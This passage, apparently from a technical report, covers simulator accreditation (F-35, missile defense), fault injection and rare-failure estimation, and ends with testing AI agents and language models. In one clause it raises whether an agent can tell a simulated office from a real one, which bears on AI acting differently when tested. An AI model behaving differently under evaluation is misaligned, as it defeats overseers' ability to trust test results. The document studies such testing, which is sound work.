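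The minimum requirement for a match is also quite permissive, since the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and measured averages need only overlap. If a simulator predicts an average detection range of 100 kilometres, give or take 20, and the average measured in flight is 130, give or take 15, the intervals overlap between 115 and 120 even though the prediction is 30 kilometres short. Larger uncertainties make overlap easier, so a programme needs its own limit on the difference between the averages.

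NASA requires people who use a simulator beyond its permitted uses, or outside the conditions in which engineers checked it, to attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much and the likely consequences.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a stealth fighter designed to attack targets behind modern air defenses, which American test ranges could only partly reproduce. DOT&E (2024) described this problem in a report; the Project on Government Oversight obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request, according to The Spokesman-Review. Some ranges had transmitters that imitated modern missile radars, but the China Lake range in California had only older types. In the hardest trials against crewed aircraft, four of the six attackers were supposed to have the capabilities of the newest fighters, but only one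 trial used such an aircraft. The open-air tests therefore effectively measured the F-35's defensive performance against older fighters.

Testers could not fire live missiles at the pilots, so even the open-air trials were partly simulated. Range computers calculated each missile's flight, and a model generated the warnings that the F-35 pilots saw. The model tracked missiles perfectly and could display a radar track while the radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than those the aircraft would give in combat, and that they sometimes skewed engagements in the F-35's favour. Safety rules prevented the live-missile tests that could have measured the error. Comparing a combat simulator with these trials would therefore partly mean comparing one model with another.

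The Pentagon tested the F-35 in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a combat simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. F-35 pilots sat in cockpits with the aircraft's full controls and displays, inside domes that showed the outside view. Current and former military aviators flew the enemy fighters from similar cockpits with generic controls. Software simulated the F-35, the missiles, the ground defenses, supporting aircraft and the physical surroundings. The simulated F-35s never broke down and began each mission already refuelled. In reality, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, its review for fiscal 2023, found that on average only 30 per cent of the American fleet could perform all its assigned missions.

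The F-35 simulator was years late. DOT&E approved the start of formal operational testing in December 2018. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) reported that the programme had expected full-rate production at the end of 2019. The fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported that verification and validation were still delaying the trials, which had no official date. A year later, DOT&E considered the new target of August 2023 at risk. Manufacturers had built more than 900 aircraft by the time the trials took place.

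AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, credits a change of method with ending the delay. In late 2022 the F-35 test team recommended a "non-traditional" approach to accreditation. Its members joined the validation work and took over management of the whole simulator programme. This brought in experienced testers but also meant the team waiting to use the simulator was helping to show that it was good enough. DOT&E remained a separate check.

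The F-35 test programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies, which affected the models of the F-35, the battlespace and other friendly and enemy systems. It examined the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate. The verification and validation report that DOT&E cites is dated 7 September, six days after accreditation, although the work may have finished earlier.

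Pilots completed the 64 scored missions by 21 September. They defended against aircraft in 11, defended against cruise missiles in 22, and attacked enemy aircraft, air defenses and ground targets in 31. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to an annual report describes the missions as the final 42 per cent of the required mission trials, with modern threats in greater numbers than the ranges could offer.

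The public still can't see how the F-35 performed in the 64 simulated trials, because the full report is classified and the released copy blacks out nearly all the simulator results. The released copy does disclose that limits on the cruise-missile trials, about a third of the total, "effectively precluded" an end-to-end assessment of the F-35's performance in that mission. The open-air tests had the same problem. According to Breaking Defense, General Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's combat command, told reporters that the JSE had "proven to be very accurate", but outsiders can't check this without a published comparison.

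The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. By then the accredited simulator was out of date, because it represented the software the aircraft had used at the start of formal testing in 2018. Testers could not use it for two later versions that they evaluated in 2021 and 2022. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists a plan to accredit an update in fiscal 2026. In its fiscal 2025 review, DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had a contract for only one more delivery of the F-35 model after the release due the following year.

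The Navy has also begun using the JSE with uncrewed aircraft. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to direct several uncrewed aircraft against simulated threats. Pilots can try out tactics this way without a formal accreditation. The Navy would need a new accreditation to use such missions as official evidence of how well the uncrewed aircraft fight, because the 2023 decision covered a different use.

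### Anchoring missile-defense models to flight tests

Missile defense has the same shortage of realistic threats to test against. In its fiscal 2025 review, DOT&E found that independent accreditation of the Missile Defense Agency's models had sped up but still had significant gaps. Patriot had no accredited model for tests of the wider system. The agency had also not validated its models of the debris left by an intercept, and radars and later interceptors may have to distinguish the remaining warheads from that debris.

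Keeping the threats current is harder. DOT&E has reported since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops flight-test targets and detailed models of them. It recommends targets with adjustable characteristics, so testers can quickly explore many possible versions of a threat. Such targets would cover more of the uncertainty about a known type of missile, but testers would still have to think of the right characteristics to adjust.

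DOT&E also wants the relevant intercept flights to happen before the simulated runs that count as official evidence. In December 2024 it rejected the agency's test plan because the plan provided too few resources for future flights. The agency also analysed how its systems performed in real attacks during fiscal 2025, and DOT&E called this work highly valuable for assessing performance and deciding what to add to the tests.

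To anchor a simulator with a flight test, engineers first simulate the planned conditions and record the predictions. Instruments then measure what happens in the flight. Because the target never follows the planned path exactly, engineers rerun the simulation with the actual path and weather before comparing its results with the measurements. If the two disagree, they look for the cause and correct the model. They need another flight to validate the correction because they used the first to tune the model.

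A simulator that agrees with every flight can still be wrong in conditions that nobody has flown. A standard result about radar shows how. Let σ be a target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves, and let R be the greatest distance at which the radar can detect it. If only background noise hides the echo, then

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

A target with one ten-thousandth of the cross-section is therefore detectable at a tenth of the distance. The Department of Defense allows engineers to extrapolate with physical laws like this one if they understand the limits of the simulation and estimate the uncertainty. If the target carries a jammer that drowns out its own echo, however, the relation becomes

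R ∝ σ^(1/2)

With jamming, the same reduction in cross-section cuts the distance to a hundredth. A simulator that always used the rule for radar without jamming could match the results of any number of flights without jamming and still badly underestimate how much a stealthier target would gain from a jammer.

Combinations of conditions add to the problem. Five conditions with three settings each give 243 combinations, and a dozen flights would cover fewer than 5 per cent of them. Engineers can spread the flights across the range of conditions, but they then have to assume that the simulator is also accurate between the combinations they tested. NASA's definition of a simulator's "domain of validation" rests on this assumption, because it includes the whole region around the points that matched.

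The assumption is often reasonable for a missile's path, which changes smoothly with speed and launch angle. It is weaker for the software that separates warheads from decoys, because of the thresholds that Parnas described. Even if engineers run the real software inside the simulator, a small error in a simulated sensor reading may reverse the software's classification.

### What accrediting an agent's test environment would require

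Suppose a developer wants to use a simulated office to show that an AI agent rarely deletes files its user wanted to keep. The intended use is the easiest item to supply. The developer would name the agent, its tools, the kinds of office task and the highest acceptable deletion rate. An environment good enough for ranking several agents might be unsuitable for showing that deletions are rare, because a ranking can be correct even when all the estimated rates are too low.

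Some of the comparison data already exist, such as the real replies that ClawsBench used to check its imitation office tools. But recordings that developers use to fix bugs can't also validate the repaired version. Developers would need fresh recordings for that, as well as a comparison of the agent's behaviour on matched simulated and real tasks.

This is easier in one respect than testing missile defense, because agents can perform thousands of real tasks for less than the price of an intercept flight. But showing directly that deletions occur in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real tasks without a deletion, and the developer would then hardly need the simulator to support that claim. For rarer harms, testers could compare simulated and real tasks on more frequent events that precede the harm, such as how often the agent issues a delete command or asks for permission first.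 These events would serve the same purpose as detection ranges in a radar test.

Developers have no agreed acceptance limit for how far an agent's simulated and real behaviour may differ before a test result becomes unusable. No established body has the equivalent of an operational test agency's authority to reject an environment for a particular use. Outside groups evaluate AI models, but this is different from accrediting the environments in which others test them.

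It is also unclear how to define the tested region for office requests. Engineers measure aircraft trials by speed, altitude and distance, so they can tell whether a new condition lies between two they have already tested. Office requests have no comparable scale. "Delete the old drafts" and "delete the old draft contracts" differ by one word, and the second may cover documents that a company is legally required to keep. Without something like the radar equation, testers have little basis for extending results from one request to another. NASA (2026) has added guidance on applying its standard to AI models, which could help where a language model writes the simulated tools' replies, but the guidance would not by itself supply a scale for the tasks.

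Any accreditation would also need an expiry rule. The F-35 simulator became outdated over several years as the aircraft's software changed, but a developer can replace an agent's language model overnight, and an outside service can change its replies without notice. Automated comparisons with the real tools could catch many changes in the services. A new language model would need fresh comparisons of behaviour, including a check, absent from the Pentagon's procedure, of whether the agent can tell the simulated office from a real one.

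## Fault-injection experiments on conventional software

Engineers inject faults to see how software copes with them, because faults seldom occur in tests otherwise. Even in an accurate simulator of an aircraft or a battle, a simulated computer fails only if someone makes it fail. Hardware-in-the-loop tests use real computers, but these break too rarely to provide many examples.

### One campaign, step by step

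In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) described an injection campaign in terms of four sets: the faults, the system's activity during injection, the readings engineers take, and the measures they calculate from those readings.

Several of the same researchers tested Delta-4, a European design for a network of computers that keeps working when one of them breaks. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) reports almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each on a network of four computers. A controller card linked each computer to the network, checked itself for errors and had to disconnect its computer when it found one. The researchers injected faults into one card and watched whether the other three computers went on exchanging messages correctly.

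The researchers forced the pins of 86 chips on the card to 0 or 1, up to three pins at a time. Most of the faults were intermittent, because the team thought that kind was the most likely in service. Meanwhile the computers exchanged two types of message traffic at varying rates, which matters because a fault in an idle circuit may do nothing. Sensors showed that 93 per cent of the faults in a typical set of runs caused an error. The researchers left the others out of their estimates because those faults had never tested the defenses.

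For each run they recorded whether the card detected the error and whether the other computers carried on correctly. Some errors disappeared undetected. These might have been harmless or might have caused trouble after the five minutes, so a cautious estimate counts them as failures.

Many campaigns recognise a failure by comparing each run with a fault-free one, often called a golden run. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a fault-tolerant chip whose designers first simulated it without faults and saved the final contents of every register. They then reran the last part of the simulation many times, flipped one random bit at a random moment in each run, and compared the results with the saved ones. This method works best when runs are otherwise identical. In software with many parallel tasks, small timing differences can change the output even without a fault.

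The first version of Delta-4 tolerated 85 per cent of the activated faults. The team used the failures to debug the communication software, and a later version tolerated 90 per cent. With new cards that had duplicate circuits, the system tolerated 99.55 per cent, or all but 18 of 4,019 faults (95 per cent confidence interval, 99.34 to 99.70). The researchers credit most of this improvement to the cards.

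### What the injected faults represent

Forcing a pin to 0 or 1 imitates an electrical fault in a chip. Other campaigns use different faults, which represent different dangers.

| Injected fault | What it represents | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped bit | A particle strike or electrical disturbance | Software can't reach every circuit that a particle can |
| Corrupted sensor message | A failing sensor, a bad connection or jamming | Testers have to guess the pattern and timing of the bad values |
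| Failed component | A crash, a loss of power or a cut link | Real components may go on sending wrong data instead of stopping |
| Seeded programming error | A bug that survived testing | Nobody knows what the remaining bugs look like |

*Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that particle accelerators are the most widely accepted way to inject faults physically, and that simulations commonly use bit flips as a substitute. A real particle strike begins in a transistor and may affect several parts of the processor before it reaches the software. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), which studies a program that looks for anomalies in satellite data, gives this as one reason a poorly designed injection tool can produce unrealistic results. Injecting faults into a detailed model of the processor covers more of the routes from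 transistor to software than changing values in the program does.

Small satellite projects often can't afford the more realistic methods. *Using Fault Injection on the Nanosatellite Subsystems Integration Testing* (2021) describes hardware faults as difficult to stage in a laboratory and usually destructive. Injecting faults by changing the software is cheaper, but projects forbid such changes in their final stages. Corrupting the messages between subsystems avoids both problems, although it can't show what a particle strike would do inside a subsystem.

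### From coverage to a failure rate

Whether a system tolerates a fault can depend on what it is doing at the time. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, therefore defines fault-handling coverage, c, over pairs of a fault f and an activity a:

c = Σ p(f, a) · h(f, a)

Here p(f, a) is the probability of that pair among the faults that occur in service, and h(f, a) is 1 if the system tolerates it and 0 if it doesn't. If engineers draw their injections at random with these probabilities, the share that the system tolerates is an unbiased estimate of c. If they inject an equal number of each type of fault, they have to weight the results by how common each type is.

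Injection results can then put a limit on λ(1 − c), the hourly rate of untolerated faults. Suppose engineers inject 10,000 randomly drawn faults and the system tolerates all of them. By the 3/n rule, 1 − c is at most about 0.0003, so c is at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence. If one fault occurs per 10,000 hours, then

λ(1 − c) ≤ 0.0001 × 0.0003 = 0.00000003 per hour

This is about 3 failures per 100 million hours. Engineers would need 100 million hours of ordinary operation without a failure to reach the same limit, because faults occur on average once every 10,000 hours. The limit is still 30 times the airliner target of one failure per billion hours. To meet that target at the same fault rate, the system would have to tolerate 300,000 injected faults in a row.

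The result holds only for the population of faults the engineers sampled. If 1 per cent of real faults are of a kind they left out, and the system tolerates none of them, the limit rises to about one failure per million hours, or 34 times the original figure. Injecting more faults of the kinds they included would barely change this.

To allow for bursts of faults, Arlat and colleagues correct the coverage c for the chance that a second fault arrives while the system is still handling the first. If handling takes an average time τ, further faults arrive at a rate λ*, and a second fault always defeats the system, coverage falls to about c − λ*τ. With a handling time of one second and one fault per 10,000 hours, the reduction is about 3 in 100 million. It rises to 1.7 percentage points at 60 faults an hour, the rate SIDC estimated per gigabyte of memory at the peak of the November 2025 solar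 storm. At that rate, a system with 99.97 per cent coverage in quiet conditions would have about one untolerated fault an hour, which experiments that inject one fault at a time would not reveal.

Small uncertainties in coverage have a large effect on the estimated time to first failure. Arlat and colleagues calculated that the best version of Delta-4 would run 500 to 2,000 times as long before its first failure as a single computer. The range reflects different assumptions about what happens when a fault also knocks healthy computers off the network. It widens to between 400 and 4,000 times when the confidence interval on coverage is included.

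### A flight computer in a neutron beam

Beam tests can provide estimates of both λ and c. In February 2004, researchers from NASA and the avionics maker Honeywell put a flight computer in a neutron beam at Los Alamos while it controlled a simulated Boeing 737 in level flight at 34,000 feet. The neutrons had a similar range of energies to those at that altitude, but about a million times as many arrived each second. *Testing a Flight Control System for Neutron-Induced Disturbances* (Belcastro, Eure and Hess, 2006) reports 100 runs in the beam and about 100 outside it. Each run lasted an hour unless something stopped it, and the computer spent 54 hours in the beam.

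In *Closed-Loop Neutron Particle Effects Testing on a Recoverable Flight Control Computer*, Eure, Belcastro and colleagues describe a computer in which two processors calculated every command and hardware compared their results at each clock cycle. If the results differed, the computer discarded both and went back to data saved in protected memory. During one such recovery, the computer repeated its previous commands for about a third of a second, and the simulated aircraft's flight did not noticeably change.

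The computer recovered in this way 300 times and rebooted 15 times, and the simulated flights continued. Another 31 times, it lost communication or synchronisation with the simulator, and the flight failed. In one run it recovered 31 times before stopping, and the aircraft went out of control. None of these events happened outside the beam.

Belcastro and colleagues blame the failed flights on "strike counters" left over from the computer's original design for managing information on the Boeing 777. The counters shut the computer down if it had to recover too many times within a set period. The beam had compressed about a million hours of neutron strikes into each hour, so the researchers excluded these failures from their assessment of the new design. Their measurements partly support this exclusion. Even at the beam position that caused the most recoveries, the measured rate implies about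 one recovery per 35,000 hours at cruising altitude, and a tenfold rise in radiation would still leave thousands of hours between recoveries. But the counters were active in every run, so the experiment could not confirm that the flights would have succeeded without them.

Excluding the failures raises the coverage estimate. If each recovery, reboot or loss represents one fault, the computer tolerated 91 per cent of the faults. Without the 31 losses, it tolerated all of the remaining 315, which puts c above about 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

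Level flight was also an easy test. In one run the team switched off the recovery mechanism, and a fault reset the commands to the control surfaces. The aircraft still showed no noticeable disturbance, because the commands changed so little. An uneventful level flight is therefore weak evidence that the recovery mechanism would work during a difficult landing.

The results also apply to only one generation of electronics. Eure and colleagues mention an earlier neutron test of a flight computer with 1980s technology, whose larger circuits and higher voltages protected it. The 2004 computer used 1990s chips with smaller circuits. NASA has used a similar arrangement to test a flight computer with fourfold redundancy, exposing it to strong radio fields while a simulated 737 responded to its commands.

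### Seeding bugs in satellite software

Bugs are harder to imitate than radiation because they come from human mistakes. *Emulation of Software Faults* (2006) reports that many of the bugs in a large collection of real ones fell into a few well-defined types. The researchers turned these types into rules for a technique called G-SWFIT, which searches a program's machine code for places where a programmer could have made one of these mistakes, such as leaving out a function call, and edits the code to reproduce it. Engineers can therefore use it on commercial components whose source code they don't have.

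Natella tested how accurately a prototype tool could inject bugs into machine code, using software designed to run a space telescope and send its data to the ground. The tool put 12,380 bugs into the machine code of this software and its operating system. Natella compared these with 18,183 bugs that another tool had put into the source code by the same rules. Only 5,927 of the machine-code bugs, or 48 per cent, matched bugs in the source code.

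Most of the mismatches arose because compilers copy some short pieces of code into many places. A programmer's mistake in one of those pieces appears in every copy, but the tool changed one copy at a time. Natella concluded that developers could make the tool more accurate by fixing problems the comparison revealed. The experiment measured the tool's accuracy and did not estimate how well the satellite would tolerate a bug.

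Engineers also seed bugs to measure how good their tests are. *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) applied this method to three pieces of software from satellites now in orbit. The software's existing tests detected a share of the seeded bugs consistent with the 55 to 95 per cent reported in earlier studies of similar software. A high share suggests that the tests are good, but it raises doubts about using the same bugs to measure fault tolerance, because the bugs left in released software are the ones its tests missed.

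### Whether seeded bugs resemble real ones

In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) judged whether seeded bugs were realistic by checking whether they would realistically have escaped testing. They put more than 40,000 bugs into a database system and ran a real test suite on the faulty versions, about 2 million runs in all. They concluded that 15 per cent of the bugs would not have escaped.

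Natella's thesis extended the work to two databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and to RTEMS, the operating system under the satellite software. Natella ran 50 of the developers' own tests against each of about 76,000 seeded bugs, for a total of 3.8 million runs. Natella classed a bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests detected it. This applied to 15 per cent of the bugs in MySQL, 23 per cent in PostgreSQL and 72 per cent in RTEMS.

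The figure for RTEMS is high partly because its developers test it thoroughly. Their full test suite runs 96 per cent of the code, compared with 76 per cent for MySQL and 66 per cent for PostgreSQL, so the tests are more likely to run the code that contains a seeded bug. The same injection technique can therefore be fairly realistic on one program and unrealistic on another.

A bug's type made no statistically significant difference to whether it was representative, but its location did. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), the journal version of this work, proposes choosing locations automatically from measures such as the size of each piece of code and its connections to other pieces. In the thesis, this method removed up to 69 per cent of the seeded bugs, which also reduced the number of experiments to run.

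A bug that escapes short tests might still show up quickly under heavy use. Natella checked this by running 9,280 versions of MySQL for half an hour each on a demanding series of transactions. Each version contained an artificial bug that at most three tests had detected. Only 2.4 per cent failed, so most of the bugs were hard to find. But artificial bugs can be hard to find without resembling the mistakes programmers make. *IBIR* (2020) addresses the resemblance more directly by using reports of real bugs to decide what to change and where.

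The choice of bugs also affects what kinds of failure engineers see. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared a rule-based injector with two language models they had trained on real bugs. They tested all three on OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, in 122 runs, altering one function in each run. In the part of OpenStack that manages virtual computers, all three injectors altered the same 20 functions. The rule-based bugs caused one crash at start-up and seven silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but left something unusable. One language model's bugs caused six crashes and two silent failures, and the other's caused five crashes and four silent failures.

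A monitor that detects only crashes would therefore look better in tests with the language models' bugs. De Rosa and colleagues caught the silent failures by checking the results directly, for example by writing data to a new storage volume and reading it back. The numbers are too small to estimate how often each kind of failure would occur in service, but they show that a coverage estimate depends on who or what wrote the bugs.

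### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering is the practice of injecting failures into large services while real customers are using them. Netflix made it well known in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Other experiments slow down a network connection, block access to a database or cut off a whole data centre.

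Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each second, and predict that it will stay steady during a particular failure. They then inject that failure and compare the affected customers with a similar group whose service they left alone. If the measure drops too far, they stop the experiment and look for the weakness.

The main advantage of injecting faults into a live system is that the traffic, settings and connections between services are real, so engineers don't have to guess how customers behave or rely on a simulator's model of another company's software. The experiments can reveal problems that depend on scale, which a small test copy with little traffic might never show. For example, when one server fails, thousands of customers' devices may repeat their requests at once and overload the remaining servers.

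Experiments on live traffic harm customers if the prediction is wrong. Engineers reduce the harm by starting with a small share of traffic and setting automatic limits that end the experiment. These precautions also weaken the evidence, because an experiment on 1 per cent of customers may not trigger an overload that would occur if all of them were affected. The approach suits services where a brief interruption is a nuisance and engineers can quickly restore the previous state. It is unsuitable where a failure could endanger people, as when crashing a flight computer on an airliner carrying passengers to test whether the others take over.

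Engineers can find some of the same weaknesses before release. Filibuster, one of the tools that De Rosa and colleagues list, makes calls between services fail. It puts no customers at risk, but its results depend on how closely the test system resembles the live one. Live experiments, however, sample only the conditions on the day they run. Even 10,000 shutdowns without harm would give a coverage limit only for shutdowns under similar conditions, and would provide no evidence about a server that keeps running and returns wrong answers.

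### What fault injection cannot reveal

Fault injection can't show that the requirements are wrong. Suppose a missile-defense program is required to ignore any object below a certain speed, and an enemy builds a missile slower than that. The program will ignore the missile with or without an injected fault, so comparing the runs will show no difference. Natella describes research in which testers put errors into a requirements document to see whether reviewers would notice them. This measures how well the reviewers find errors, but someone who understands the real conditions still has to judge whether the original requirements are correct.

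Injection also provides no evidence about faults missing from the fault model. Natella distinguishes defects in a fault-handling mechanism from mistaken assumptions about the faults it must handle. For example, engineers may assume that a broken component stops sending data, or that two components won't fail for the same reason. If they inject only faults that fit these assumptions, they may confirm that the mechanism works as designed without discovering that real faults behave differently.

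A campaign can still reveal unexpected consequences of the faults on its list. In the Delta-4 tests, some faults in one controller card also made healthy computers disconnect from the network, and the researchers added this behaviour to their reliability model. They found it because they injected electrical faults and let the effects spread instead of deciding in advance how a faulty card would behave, though they still chose which pins to disturb and for how long. Engineers can add a fault to the list once it has happened in service, as with the paired sensor spikes on Qantas Flight 72.

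## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Fault injection requires engineers to specify the fault. Some accidents happen without any part breaking, when ordinary events such as a gust of wind, a slow reaction and a noisy sensor reading coincide within the same few seconds. A simulator that generates each event with its real-world probability will eventually produce such combinations, and engineers can estimate how often the system would fail in service by counting the failures. If failures are rare, counting them this way takes too long.

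### The cost of counting failures

Suppose engineers draw n runs from the operational profile and count the failures, a method known as direct sampling. If each run fails with probability P, they will see about nP failures, and the count will typically vary by about √(nP) either way. The relative error of their estimate is therefore

√(nP) / nP = 1/√(nP)

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about n = 100/P runs. If P is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which would take about 190 years on one machine at a minute each. By the 3/n rule, 3 million runs without a failure would show that P is at most about one in a million, but they wouldn't distinguish a system that fails once in 5 million runs from one that never fails.

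Engineers who want only the right order of magnitude need fewer runs. About 3/P runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and the estimate will then almost always be within a factor of ten of the truth.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular run x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the total probability of all the runs that fail:

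P = Σ p(x) f(x)

Now suppose engineers alter the simulator so that it produces run x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered simulator, in which each failure counts for the run's weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. If the change made a run 1,000 times as likely, a failure in it counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every failing run where p(x) is above zero.

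For example, suppose a system fails when two independent sensors drop out in the same run, each with probability 0.001. The failure probability is one in a million. If engineers raise each dropout probability to 0.5 in the simulation, a quarter of the runs fail on average, and each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. Multiplying the weight by a quarter gives the original probability of one in a million. The relative error after n runs is √(3/n), so an error of 10 per cent takes 300 runs, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

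This works so well because the engineers knew how the system fails. Suppose it also fails, unknown to them, when both sensors work but a radio link drops, which happens once in 100,000 runs. The real failure probability is then about 11 in a million. Both sensors work in only a quarter of the altered runs, so there is about one chance in 1,300 that any of the 300 runs includes the second kind of failure. The engineers will almost certainly report one in a million, give or take 10 per cent, which is about 11 times too low. If a run does include the second kind of failure, it has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to more than 1,000 times the true value. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is correct on average even though almost every individual estimate is too low.

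A common precaution is to draw a share 1 − α of the runs from the unaltered simulator, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This prevents the wild overestimates, but it finds an unsuspected kind of failure no faster than direct sampling would.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this precaution to calculate upper limits on failure probabilities, and checks them against direct simulation. In one test, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. The researchers chose starting positions and speeds that would be safe if the car could slow down at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. A hundred million direct simulations put the collision probability at 0.00845. As the number of runs, n, increased, the gap between this figure and the limit from importance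 sampling shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with roughly 1/√n for direct sampling. However, one collision in every 118 runs is not a rare failure. In a second test, on a small drone, the method gave a limit of 0.0138 after a million runs, against 0.0143 from direct sampling and a true value of about 0.0137, so the benefit was small.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) describes simulations in which the behaviour of the car in front was altered so that it tended to speed up and then brake hard. The weighted crash rates converged on those from direct simulation, with about 100,000 times fewer tests. The saving was far smaller for near misses, which are more common. The agreement with direct simulation confirms that the weights were right, but it provides no evidence about whether real drivers brake as the simulated ones do, because both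 sets of runs used the same model of the driver in front.

### Splitting

In splitting, engineers divide the route to failure into stages and restart the simulator from the runs that have gone furthest, without changing the probabilities of events. For two aircraft on converging paths, each stage might be a smaller distance between them. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before.

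Suppose there are six stages, and a run has a 0.1 probability of reaching each stage from the one before. Engineers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. They copy those 100 to make 1,000 new starting points, continue each copy with fresh random events, and repeat this until the sixth stage. Multiplying the six observed fractions gives an estimate of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

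The squared relative error of each fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, the six squared errors add up to 0.054, and the relative error of the product is √0.054, or about 23 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same relative error, compared with 6,000 for splitting.

The stages are never fully independent, because copies share a history. If most of the runs at the fourth stage descend from one early run, they explore only one route to failure, and the true error is larger than 23 per cent. Splitting also needs some measure of how close a run is to failing. Distance works well for aircraft, but a measure is harder to find for software that fails on one exact combination of inputs, since a run may look normal until it fails.

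### Adaptive stress testing and the ACAS X studies

Engineers also want to see what a failure looks like so that they can fix its cause. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a way to search a simulator for the likeliest path to failure. At each time step t, the simulator normally draws a random disturbance x(t), such as a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the disturbances instead. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for using improbable disturbances. Among the runs that fail, it therefore prefers the one with the highest value of

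log p(x(1)) + log p(x(2)) + … + log p(x(T))

The penalty matters because a failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and engineers learn little from a search that keeps finding this case.

The program can vary the disturbances without controlling them directly, by choosing the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generators. It can replay any run exactly by reusing its seeds. It tries many continuations from each point and returns more often to the ones that have done best. Engineers can therefore test the real software without access to its internal state.

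The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing runs, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. If one failing run has a probability of one in a billion, and a million others each have a probability of one in 10 billion, the system fails about once in 10,000 runs. The share of the search's runs that fail can't be used as the failure rate either, because the search steers towards failure. A search that finds no failures may also have missed some.

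Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them how to avoid a collision. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, is intended to replace TCAS, which follows fixed rules. ACAS Xa instead takes its advice from large tables that an optimisation program calculated in advance. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They searched encounters involving two or three aircraft, and also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. According to NASA's summary of an earlier paper on this work, the search did significantly better than direct sampling, both at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. The researchers gave their results to the development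 team while the design could still change. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes a similar search on a prototype for small drones.

To estimate a collision rate, engineers need an encounter model, which gives the probability of each way in which aircraft can come close. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, explains that these models cover features such as speed, heading, turn rate and climb rate, and that researchers tuned them with large sets of radar recordings. Engineers simulate only the encounters, because most flying hours contain none, and then calculate

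near collisions per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a near collision in an encounter

For the European validation of ACAS Xa, engineers simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Their encounter model drew on a little over 12 million hours of radar data, or about one recorded hour for every 2,500 simulated. A type of encounter that occurs on average once in 10 million hours would occur about 3,000 times in 30 billion hours, but there is about a 30 per cent chance that the recordings contain no examples of it. The model can generate some of these missing encounters by combining recorded features in new ways. Engineers had even less relevant radar data for ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, so they used models of encounters between crewed aircraft.

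Stroeve also found that the usual calculations often underestimate the probability of a collision. Engineers typically simulate an encounter without sensor errors, then add the altimeter error to the final vertical distance. In flight, a wrong altitude reading can change the system's advice, the pilot's response and the rest of the encounter. When Stroeve included sensor errors in the simulation itself, the probability of a near collision was often higher. Differences in how pilots responded had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa, yet the standard model assumes that every pilot reacts to the first instruction after five seconds. Designers tune ACAS X with simulations like these, so Stroeve recommends that the authorities use sufficiently independent simulations to approve it.

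### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many thousands of times and then a harmful one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times daily.

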